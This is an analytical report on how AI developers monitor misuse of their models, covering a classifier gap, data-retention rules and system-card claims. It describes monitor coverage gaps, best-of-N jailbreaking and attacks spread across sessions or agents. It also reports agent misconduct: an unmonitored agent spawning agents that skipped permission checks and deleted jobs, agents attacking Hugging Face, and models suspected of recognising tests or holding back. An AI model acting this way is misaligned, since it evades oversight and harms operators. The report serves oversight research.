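Another reason Anthropic gave for thinking the gap very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk is that the conversations were mostly short, while someone making a weapon would need help for weeks. But the 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per contractor, or roughly 240 a month, and a contractor could have got help for weeks through short conversations by asking a few questions about one topic each week. To check whether anyone did this, Anthropic would need to group the transcripts by contractor, which it can do only if its records link the two.

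Anthropic could do any of this only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had kept them for just 30 days, the minimum it now sets for use of its most capable models, the transcripts from about ten of the eleven months would have been gone by the time it looked.

### How the ratings changed

Anthropic now says that the risk from known weapons in February was "low", one step above the "very low" it published at the time. According to thezvi, its August rating is also low but not negligible. Anthropic had closed the gap by August, so the gap can't be why the August rating is higher than the one published in February. One likely reason is that, according to Anthropic, the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Stronger models may be another.

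The ratings have no numerical values. thezvi says he knows of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", which makes the conclusion partly subjective. The change shows that Anthropic has become less confident, but not whether it thinks the risk has doubled or increased tenfold.

The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low" with substantial uncertainty, but the argument for it changed. In February, Anthropic based the rating on its models' limited abilities, judging that Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced groups meaningful help with such weapons. It had not yet extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses. In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic said that its models may give the relevant threat actors significant extra help. It had also changed the threshold for this risk from AI that could "significantly help" such actors to AI that can "functionally substitute"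 for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold.

thezvi accepts substitution as the main scenario but worries about considering nothing else. The change also matters for unseen use. While a model can't help, it doesn't matter who is using it. Once it may help, the rating depends more on safeguards, and a gap like the contractors' becomes relevant to novel weapons too.

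### Unchecked use inside the company

The August report also covers Anthropic's own staff, who use its models heavily. Anthropic runs two monitors that analyse stored traffic, and it publishes the share of each kind that they read. Readers would want the same figures for customers. According to rud.is, one monitor reads 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of using tools, and a still smaller share of everything else. Further filters narrow the results to about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

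Sampling 0.2% of calls gives very little protection against a single bad episode. If an agent makes 100 calls and Anthropic samples each one independently, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one. The monitor then has to recognise the problem, and the later filters have to let it through. thezvi reports that the filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that they also threw out most of the real alarms in two of the cases Anthropic tested.

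In one incident, an employee whose use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that could skip permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but says its offline monitoring still does not cover all employees.

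This was a mistake by an AI agent rather than misuse by a customer, but in both cases Anthropic can learn about unmonitored use only through its effects. Deleted jobs are easy to notice, but a contractor who had learned something about growing a pathogen would have left no visible damage.

### What the system cards add

Anthropic's system cards contain ratings too. According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, the company again used the phrase "very low but not negligible" in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, citing classifiers, controls on exemptions, the hacker programme and threat intelligence. The card came out in April 2026, the same month Anthropic learned that contractors had been using the model without the classifiers. A system card describes the safeguards Anthropic intends a model to have, which may not be running on every route.

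That question became more important with the next models. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but judges that it does not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has broader blocking. A Fable 5 user whose traffic skipped the classifiers, as the contractors' did, would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation.

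The post *Review of the CB risk determination*, on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the later Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although the company gave outsiders a near-final version to test for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour. It adds that the judgment may depend on fewer than ten experts. These are good objections, but they concern what the model can do. An outside assessor who confirmed Anthropic's findings about the model's capabilities could still miss a flag that switched off the classifiers on one platform.

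The August report covers events only up to 15 July, so it can't fill this gap for the newest models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), another LessWrong post, also notes that the report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally than misaligned models. Readers therefore have fewer explicit steps to check in the part where the contractor gap appears.

### Would Anthropic notice the next gap?

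rud.is argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical safeguard that also silenced its own log is not minor, whatever the outcome. This is fair, because Anthropic's rating is supposed to reflect how well its controls work, and for these users the control did not work at all. That nobody seems to have exploited the gap may be due to how few people want to build such weapons.

When thezvi doubted that Anthropic would notice misbehaving models, he cited 141,006 cases of unintended internet access. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar instead describes that figure as the number of runs Anthropic reviewed. The letter also asks whether Anthropic can confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. The later search of 481 million transcripts uncovered an incident from January that Anthropic did not find until August.

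Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to attempt something harmful, or at least think about it, many times before it succeeded, so monitoring would catch it at least once. thezvi is sceptical, partly because Anthropic already detects and tolerates a good deal of lesser misbehaviour, and the serious kind may not stand out. Anthropic reasons similarly about weapons, since a non-expert who needs help for weeks gives it many chances to notice. Both arguments depend on someone checking the use. On the human feedback platforms there were 133 million exchanges, and for eleven months no flag reached a reviewer.

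In the chapter on biological weapons, Anthropic concedes that there may well be similar problems it doesn't know about, and it does not claim that it would notice them. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If somebody told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic's February list of ways to get weapons help consisted mostly of jailbreaks, stolen weights and abused exemptions. thezvi still finds the low rating reasonable for now, because few people want to carry out such an attack and those who do face many obstacles. That argument is about the attackers, so it would hold even if the monitoring were poor.

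The August report also may not list every incident. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review part of the draft, and published the resulting criticism that the company had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment. An outside review might have settled how much the redactions matter, but according to The Next Web, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one and had not. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps.

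## What happens to misuse monitoring when customers' data is not kept?

If the contractors' gap had affected a customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, Anthropic would have had no transcripts to search. To avoid that risk with its strongest models, in June 2026 it began requiring their business customers to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. In its August risk report, which Business Today quotes, Anthropic wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Since Anthropic accepted those risks to store the data, it probably believes that it would miss something without it.

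### Why developers want to compare requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the rule, which took effect on 9 June. The rule applies to Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and to future models of similar ability. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. An organisation with ZDR had to turn on retention for a workspace, a separate area of its account, before it could use the new models there. ZDR still applied to its other workspaces and to its use of older models.

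OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of misuse spread across conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Security staff ordinarily ask such questions, so noticing the pattern requires a record of the earlier conversation.

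One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Stored text would show 300 near-copies of the same question, but a developer could catch this attack without storing text, by counting how often it blocks each account. Counting blocks doesn't help with Houze's example, because the classifier there has no reason to block anything, so her example is the better argument for keeping text.

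Attackers can also divide the work among AI agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September misuse report in which attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Checking any one agent's requests would have revealed only part of the operation.

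Stolen API keys cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests sent with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. The theft shows up as a change from what the customer normally asks, and a developer needs a record of normal use to notice it.

### What this means for earlier conclusions

Anthropic wrote in August that it believes 30-day retention is "essential" for detecting and preventing sophisticated attacks that span many requests. If that is right, its monitoring for such attacks covered close to none of its zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic before June, and an earlier finding that they were rare could only have applied to customers whose text Anthropic stored.

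The same is still true of most of Anthropic's models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic said it would not impose a similar requirement on the latest version of Opus, its next most capable line. Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that abuse is probably more common on older models, because some have weaker safeguards, but he gave no figures. He expects Anthropic to extend the rule to those models.

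The rule doesn't show that Anthropic's earlier conclusions were wrong. Anthropic justified the rule by the new models' greater abilities, and an attack that goes unnoticed on a weaker model may do little harm. Its February rating for biological weapons also depended on blocking, which works without stored text. Its conclusions about hacking and fraud lose more support, because the individual steps often look legitimate, so a classifier is less likely to block them.

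Stolen keys also weaken the case for assuming little misuse in ZDR traffic, which rested on who the customers are. Anthropic reports that it has seen thieves use enterprise customers' credentials. Thieves who take whatever keys they find have no reason to avoid those of ZDR customers, and thieves who know about retention would prefer them. Misuse through stolen keys could therefore be at least as common in ZDR traffic as elsewhere, even if the customers themselves are respectable.

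### Why customers refused

The rule was hardest to accept on cloud platforms, because many customers had chosen them to keep their data away from the model's developer. When Fable 5 launched on Amazon Bedrock, AWS required customers to opt in to data sharing before they could use it. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* objects that the new models allowed no other setting, so customers had to consent to Anthropic receiving their prompts and possibly having people read them. It argues that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker.

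InfoQ (2026) reports that the arrangement was interrupted on 12 June, three days after the launch, when Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both new models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. AWS later introduced the current arrangement, in which it does not pass the content to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's help page, data retained on Google's cloud likewise stays with Google. Keeping the data with the cloud provider answers much of the objection, but it also divides the records, so if an attacker uses one account on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own platform, neither company holds the text from both.

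Several large companies restricted their use of Anthropic's models. According to Global Security Mag, the data-analysis software company Palantir pressed Anthropic for irrevocable guarantees of zero data retention (ZDR) before it would offer the latest model to its own customers. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. The consulting firm Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work involving proprietary software. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft also restricted use among its staff. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing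 so would have exposed its private questions.

The customers' reasons were mostly practical. Anthropic found that a company adding another vendor to hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and revise its contracts. Rules also limit who may see legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use outside processors under contract, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too strong. The Next Web's description of such storage as "awkward to sign off" is more accurate.

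Stored data can also reach people whom neither the developer nor the customer had in mind. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

Some security specialists thought the objections were exaggerated. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that companies already keep database, email and activity logs for security and accountability. Donald McFarlane, a board member at the security firm Xcape, was more worried, because thousands of mundane requests can together reveal very sensitive information about a company. His objection is serious, because if software can infer an attack from harmless-looking questions, it can also infer a merger or a product launch.

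Strand advised anyone with data too sensitive to store for 30 days to run an open-weight model on their own machines. That would satisfy the customer, but no developer could observe the use. Suppose ZDR customers make 40 of every 100 requests, and after the rule half of their use moves to the new model with retention and half to older models that still have ZDR. The share of requests stored would rise from 60% to 80%. Anthropic could truthfully report that it stored all use of its newest model, but a fifth of all requests would still not be stored.

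### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns of misuse without showing the text to OpenAI staff. According to The Next Web, *The Wall Street Journal* saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

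The new system adds automated checks across related interactions. OpenAI wants it to find people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and agents that keep acting after being told to stop. These checks require the text of the interactions to be stored, so a ZDR customer keeps it on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on the customer's behalf, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

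When the software finds a risk, it sends the customer the full alert and sends OpenAI only a category and a severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and show OpenAI the text, for example to appeal.

When customers' data is not kept, OpenAI may know that something serious happened without knowing what it was. If a hospital's poison specialists and a would-be poisoner both set off an alert about toxic chemicals, OpenAI might receive the same signal for both. It could suspend the hospital, ask for an explanation or do nothing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave little detail on how it would handle false alarms.

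OpenAI's promise is about its employees. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, it doesn't mean that OpenAI's systems cannot see the text, because software that scans the data has to decrypt and read it. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed over how long a period the system compares interactions, how it decides that two are related, or whether it can link requests an attacker makes through different customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a technical white paper for September, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it.

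OpenAI is also working on a stricter form of privacy called private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI was running early tests of it in November. Any safety check would then have to run inside the protected system, and OpenAI would know only what that check reported.

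### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers hold the records themselves. It opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November.

Anthropic's real-time checks still run on each request. The system then writes an encrypted record to the customer's own cloud storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The customer controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.

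Anthropic's software scans these records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for the company's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs the software in occasional 15-minute scans. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, according to Pogorelec, the platform operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

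If a scan finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, but none of their text. The customer's security team can receive the case through the software it already uses for security alerts. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the team reviews the transcripts and should reply to Anthropic within seven days. Anthropic also gets an alert and some metadata, but can't open the conversations.

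It is not entirely clear how the security team finds the conversations. Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly, so a customer may need its own logs, or a tool from Anthropic, to match an identifier to a conversation. A company that keeps few logs for privacy reasons could have trouble investigating an alert.

The design works well for stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works less well when the customer, or someone on its security team, is responsible for the misuse, because the alert then goes to the suspect and Anthropic has only a category to check the suspect's explanation against. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations should make this rarer.

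Some misuse will still be hard to detect. EFS keeps records for 30 days, so if a person asks one question a week for twelve weeks, the software can never compare more than five of them. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had neither disclosed how much traffic it compares at once nor argued that 30 days is the right length. An attacker using keys stolen from ten companies would leave a tenth of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic might notice ten similar alerts, but only if each tenth was suspicious enough to trigger one.

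EFS does not cover some features, including uploaded files, batch job results and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. These features store data in their own way, so Anthropic may still hold it. The exclusions limit the privacy that EFS offers, but someone may still check the data.

Anthropic also gave up some monitoring while it built EFS. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until the new system was ready. AWS set this exception to end on Bedrock on 31 December 2026, after which it will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Anthropic's argument for storing text implies that for several months it could not reliably detect attacks spread over many requests by some of its largest customers, or by anyone who had stolen their keys. Anthropic found earlier that nobody had used its Fable and Mythos models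 for malicious cyber activity. If it reaches the same finding for this period, it will have fewer records to support it.

### Could the companies still count misuse?

The table compares what a developer can do under each arrangement. The column for 30-day retention describes Anthropic's own platform.

| Can the developer... | ZDR without a new system | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
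|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a single request? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link one customer's requests over time? | Hardly at all | Yes, for 30 days | Yes, for an undisclosed period | Yes, for up to 30 days |
| Link the text of different customers' requests? | No | Yes | Not disclosed | Apparently not |
| Read a flagged conversation? | No | Yes | Only if the customer shares it | Only if the customer shares it |
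| Count alerts? | For single requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that an alert was real misuse? | Seldom | Often | With the customer's help | With the customer's help |

Both new systems give developers something to count. OpenAI could report how many alerts it received in each category, and Anthropic could add what customers reported after investigating. This would improve on ZDR without such a system, where spread-out misuse leaves almost nothing to count.

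An alert doesn't confirm misuse. Suppose Anthropic receives 200 alerts, and customers investigate 150 of them, confirm 15, and don't reply about the other 50. Even if every reply is accurate, anywhere from 15 to 65 of the alerts could be real cases. Some replies may be inaccurate, because a company may prefer to describe an employee's misuse as a misunderstanding. If Anthropic kept the text, its reviewers could read the 50 unanswered cases themselves.

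The count of alerts would also leave out any misuse the software missed. A developer can estimate how much was missed by having staff read a random sample of traffic, but under these systems its staff can't read any of the stored text. Customers could read samples of their own conversations and report the totals, though neither company's announcement asks them to. The developer also couldn't describe an attacker's methods in a misuse report unless the customer supplied them. Neither company promised to publish the number of alerts in its risk reports.

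### Who has tested the new systems?

According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company had, by early September, published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to decide that something is unsafe. Since then, the investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe have evaluated EFS in private testing. They are customers deciding whether the product suits them, which is different from measuring how many attacks it catches. Help Net Security describes the companies that Anthropic consulted on the design as a self-selected group of large buyers.

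Customers can check part of the privacy promise for data that Anthropic still holds. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a signed log that records each time a reviewer opens a customer's content, and customers can verify that nobody has altered the log. It doesn't include automated scans, so customers can't use it to check whether the scans ran or worked.

EFS customers are still well placed to test the detection, because they receive the alerts. A bank could stage attacks through its own account, spread over several sessions, and see which ones produce a Safety Case. It would need Anthropic's agreement first, since a convincing fake attack could get its account suspended. If the bank staged 20 attacks and EFS flagged 12, the detection rate for attacks of that type would probably be between about 36% and 81%. Several banks could run the same test and pool their results to narrow that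 range.

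## Do the safety documents of OpenAI, Google and other developers name what they cannot see?

OpenAI has published some frank statements about what its monitoring misses, but most of them concern models that misbehave on their own. It has written much less about customer misuse it can't see. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it judged its safeguards against misuse sufficient but published no estimate of how much use they would not cover. Google DeepMind and xAI, which make the Gemini and Grok models, organise their documents around tests of what a model can do, which a developer can run without knowing how people will use the model.

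### What OpenAI says about Astra's traffic

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day of the release, with a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The table shows how OpenAI deals with unseen use in the card's safeguards section and in the overview. "Not mentioned" doesn't mean that OpenAI denies or overlooked a limit. The safeguards section is a public summary of an internal report, which OpenAI says also includes details that could help attackers.

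| Question | System card, safeguards section | Safety overview |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI cite real-world use as evidence that the risk is acceptable? | No misuse figures; real conversations supply some test cases | No misuse figures; some test requests "drawn from production" |
| Does it say which traffic it monitors? | For misuse, "all conversations"; for misbehaving models, Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API | For misuse, not mentioned; for misbehaving models, "all tool-using inference" |
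| Does it name zero data retention (ZDR) as a limit? | Only on how fully it can explain why it stopped a conversation | Not mentioned |
| Does it name enterprise contracts as a limit? | Not as a limit; enterprise customers can receive alerts | Not mentioned |
| Does it name cloud platforms as a limit? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Does it name resold or stolen access as a limit? | Lists "compromised trusted identities" as a threat; resale not mentioned | Not mentioned |
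| Does the stated risk change because of a limit? | No; the safeguards are "sufficient for Astra's public launch" | No |

OpenAI uses real traffic mainly to make its tests harder. It collects conversations that earlier models handled badly, or that came close to breaking its rules, and checks whether the new model and its monitors do better. It warns that error rates on the hardest of these sets don't represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the results don't show how often customers ask for forbidden help or how often they get it.

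OpenAI's claim to check "all conversations" for misuse refers to a real-time classifier with two stages. A fast program picks out messages about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model then decides whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and can block it. Coverage should therefore be close to 100% on OpenAI's own services. It is less clear on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS rather than OpenAI would have to run the check. AWS and Microsoft publish rules on what they store and who may read it, but readers can't tell from these rules whether either platform runs OpenAI's two-stage check.

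### From the tests to "sufficient"

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. In one test, experts gave it a browser's source code and no hints, and it produced a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

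OpenAI therefore can't use Anthropic's argument for its weaker models, that they would give an attacker little help even with full access. OpenAI's conclusion depends on safeguards and on what it expects attackers to do. It writes that a user can cause harm by combining individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and that it assesses the risk of whole campaigns. This kind of misuse is the hardest to detect without stored text.

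Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how well Astra and its safeguards resist attack, rather than use the company cannot observe. With Astra's classifiers off, OpenAI tested the model using prompts written to get around its training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. The search found some new jailbreaks that gave help with writing attack code, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. Four private testing companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

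These tests measure whether an attacker can get a forbidden answer, not whether OpenAI would notice somebody assembling an attack from permitted answers, which requires no jailbreak. OpenAI relies on account enforcement for this. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, software and sometimes staff review it more closely for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain attack steps together. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more for accounts it considers risky and gives its monitors more context. It gives no detection rate for this enforcement.

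Two weeks before the card came out, OpenAI told customers in a product announcement that its existing safety systems for ZDR evaluated each interaction individually. The card's safeguards section did not connect that limit to its verdict. Doing so would not have helped attackers much, since the announcement was already public. The verdict might well have stayed the same, because ZDR customers are often large, identifiable firms. But OpenAI would have had to write that it expects misuse by those customers to be rare and give its reasons, which outsiders could have checked.

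### Why OpenAI needs to know who is asking about biology

OpenAI makes a different argument about biological and chemical weapons. It worries less about one dangerous answer getting through because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help at many steps. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make that help slow and difficult to get.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. If one harmful request in six gets through, an attacker who needs 40 useful answers would have to send about 240 requests and would be refused about 200 times. This estimate is pessimistic because it counts every answer as useful, while SecureBio has pointed out that the answers a model does give vary a good deal in how risky they are.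 If OpenAI banned an account after ten refusals, the attacker would use up about 20 accounts, which is a real obstacle for most people.

Suppose instead that he uses a chatbot another company has built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's requests so that it can act against one person, but the card describes this as something customers can do and doesn't indicate that they must. Without the identifier, the 200 refusals arrive under the chatbot company's account, perhaps among a million ordinary requests. OpenAI might not notice them, and if it did, it could act against the whole company or ask the company to find the user. ZDR is less of a problem here than with cyberattacks, because a developer can count refusals without keeping any text. The number of API customers that send identifiers matters more, and OpenAI doesn't publish it in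 the safeguards section.

### Where OpenAI is exact about its limits

Astra also has a monitor for misalignment, which here means a model acting outside its user's intentions, for instance by deleting files without being asked. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions while it works and can pause the conversation. OpenAI based it on a system it uses internally, and had expanded that kind of monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation.

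OpenAI says this monitor covers Codex (its coding agent), ChatGPT and the Responses API. It doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, another way for programs to send requests, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Some Responses API requests have nothing linking them to earlier ones. OpenAI still checks each of these, but it can't join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI also says the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harm can happen before it steps in.

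The shorter overview replaces these exceptions with a statement that OpenAI monitors "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. That could be accurate if nobody can use tools with Astra through the Chat Completions API, but the reason given in the card rules out only the combination of tools and reasoning. The overview also doesn't mention that OpenAI can't link some of the requests it monitors.

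OpenAI writes in this passage that the monitor preserves its ZDR commitments and that, as a result, OpenAI can't always explain to customers in detail why it stopped a conversation. The card doesn't discuss whether the monitor also catches less when OpenAI stores nothing.

OpenAI is also careful about generalizing from one body of traffic to another. It replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' Codex tasks with Astra and found about 53% fewer serious flags than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that this was better evidence about risk inside the company than about external use, because the two kinds of use differ. Six days after the release, it revised the card to stress that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Both warnings would apply equally to a finding of little misuse among customers whose traffic OpenAI can read. OpenAI may be more exact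 here partly because customers who build agents need to know when a monitor might stop them.

### Who gets the advanced cyber abilities?

Anthropic in effect acknowledged that monitoring without stored text has limits when, for several months, it required business customers to accept data retention to use its most capable models. OpenAI instead restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities according to who the user is. Organisations apply for a programme called Daybreak, and individuals verify their identity. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, a version that refuses fewer defensive security requests. OpenAI promises to monitor these users, but in the card it doesn't list data retention as a condition or mention whether customers with zero data retention can join.

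The answer matters because Daybreak Blue completes far more attack tasks than the standard version of Astra. When OpenAI asked for working demonstrations of attacks, the standard version completed 2.4% of the tasks and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. On red-teaming tasks, in which a user attacks a system with its owner's permission, the standard version completed 7.4% and Daybreak Blue 76.9%. Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. Still, a thief who took over a Daybreak Blue account would gain far more than one who stole an ordinary account, and the thief's requests would look like the work that OpenAI had approved the owner to do. As with stolen API keys, OpenAI would need stored text to notice a change in how someone was using the account.

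OpenAI has since narrowed access to its most capable models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company gave a specialised hacking model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a more restricted tier for work such as writing attack code. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The company also said that it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, though model announcements rarely cite real-world use. Without the number of attempts, or the share of traffic in which OpenAI saw them, it is hard to tell whether attackers have become more active or OpenAI has become better at spotting them.

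OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers the next versions of Astra and Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's plan to offer the new Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red at launch. According to the same passage, monitoring continues for trusted users.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company identifies the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without further protection, tests whether a model has reached them, and prepares mitigations. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies an earlier version of the framework. That version covers cybersecurity, research on AI itself, harmful manipulation of people, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also takes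 an exploratory approach to misaligned models. Google DeepMind publishes full test results and mitigation plans in these reports and summarises them in its model cards.

Google DeepMind can test a model's capabilities before anyone outside has used it, so unseen use does not affect that part of its procedure. Unseen use matters once a model reaches one of the capability levels and the company must decide whether its mitigations are sufficient. Training the model to refuse applies wherever the model is used, while monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns works only where somebody keeps records. Readers of Google's reports should therefore check which kind of mitigation supports the decision to release a model and which ways of accessing the model it covers.

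xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also centres on testing. xAI measures the model's behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. It separately assesses what Grok can do in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and describes the method and results for each risk. A test of malicious use shows what Grok tends to do with a harmful request. Estimating harm would also require knowing how many such requests arrive, and through which routes.

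In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. Samadi's standard is that an outside reader should be able to follow a company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and an account of the remaining risk. A document that falls short of this may still be candid and useful, but the reader has to take part of the company's judgement on trust.

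By that standard, OpenAI's argument about cyber misuse of Astra is easy to follow until the last step. OpenAI describes what Astra can do, whom it worries about, which safeguards it chose and how some of them performed. It then concludes that the safeguards are sufficient, without stating how much risk remains or where. Anthropic did give a rating, "very low but not negligible", and though this was vague, Anthropic could later say that the rating had been wrong.

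### Do tests before release make field evidence unnecessary?

A developer could fairly reply that no system card could meet this criticism. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release, before any customer misuse could have been recorded. The tests were also harder on the safeguards than most real attackers would be. OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safety rules, and OpenAI mitigated the jailbreaks they found. The four outside companies could see which layer had blocked them, and still found no serious jailbreak. A ZDR customer or someone with a stolen key, who has neither advantage, would probably struggle as well, provided that the same classifiers run on their requests. Unlike a count of misuse cases, the test results apply to traffic OpenAI can't see as well as traffic it can.

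This reply is strong for blunt requests. A developer that blocks nearly every request for attack code doesn't need to read its customers' logs to believe that few of them are getting it. But the argument depends on the classifiers running everywhere, and Anthropic's were off for about 50,000 contractors while its testers were trying to break them elsewhere. The argument also doesn't cover attacks made up of permitted steps, which OpenAI includes in its own account of the threat.

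Test results may also not carry over to real use, because models sometimes recognise a test. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test might refuse more often than it would for a customer, which would make a refusal rate of 91.5% too optimistic. Because outside testers got conflicting results, thezvi suspects that Astra held back in biology tests, though he presents this only as his best reading of the data. Holding back would make the model look less capable, so a developer might give it weaker protection than it needs.

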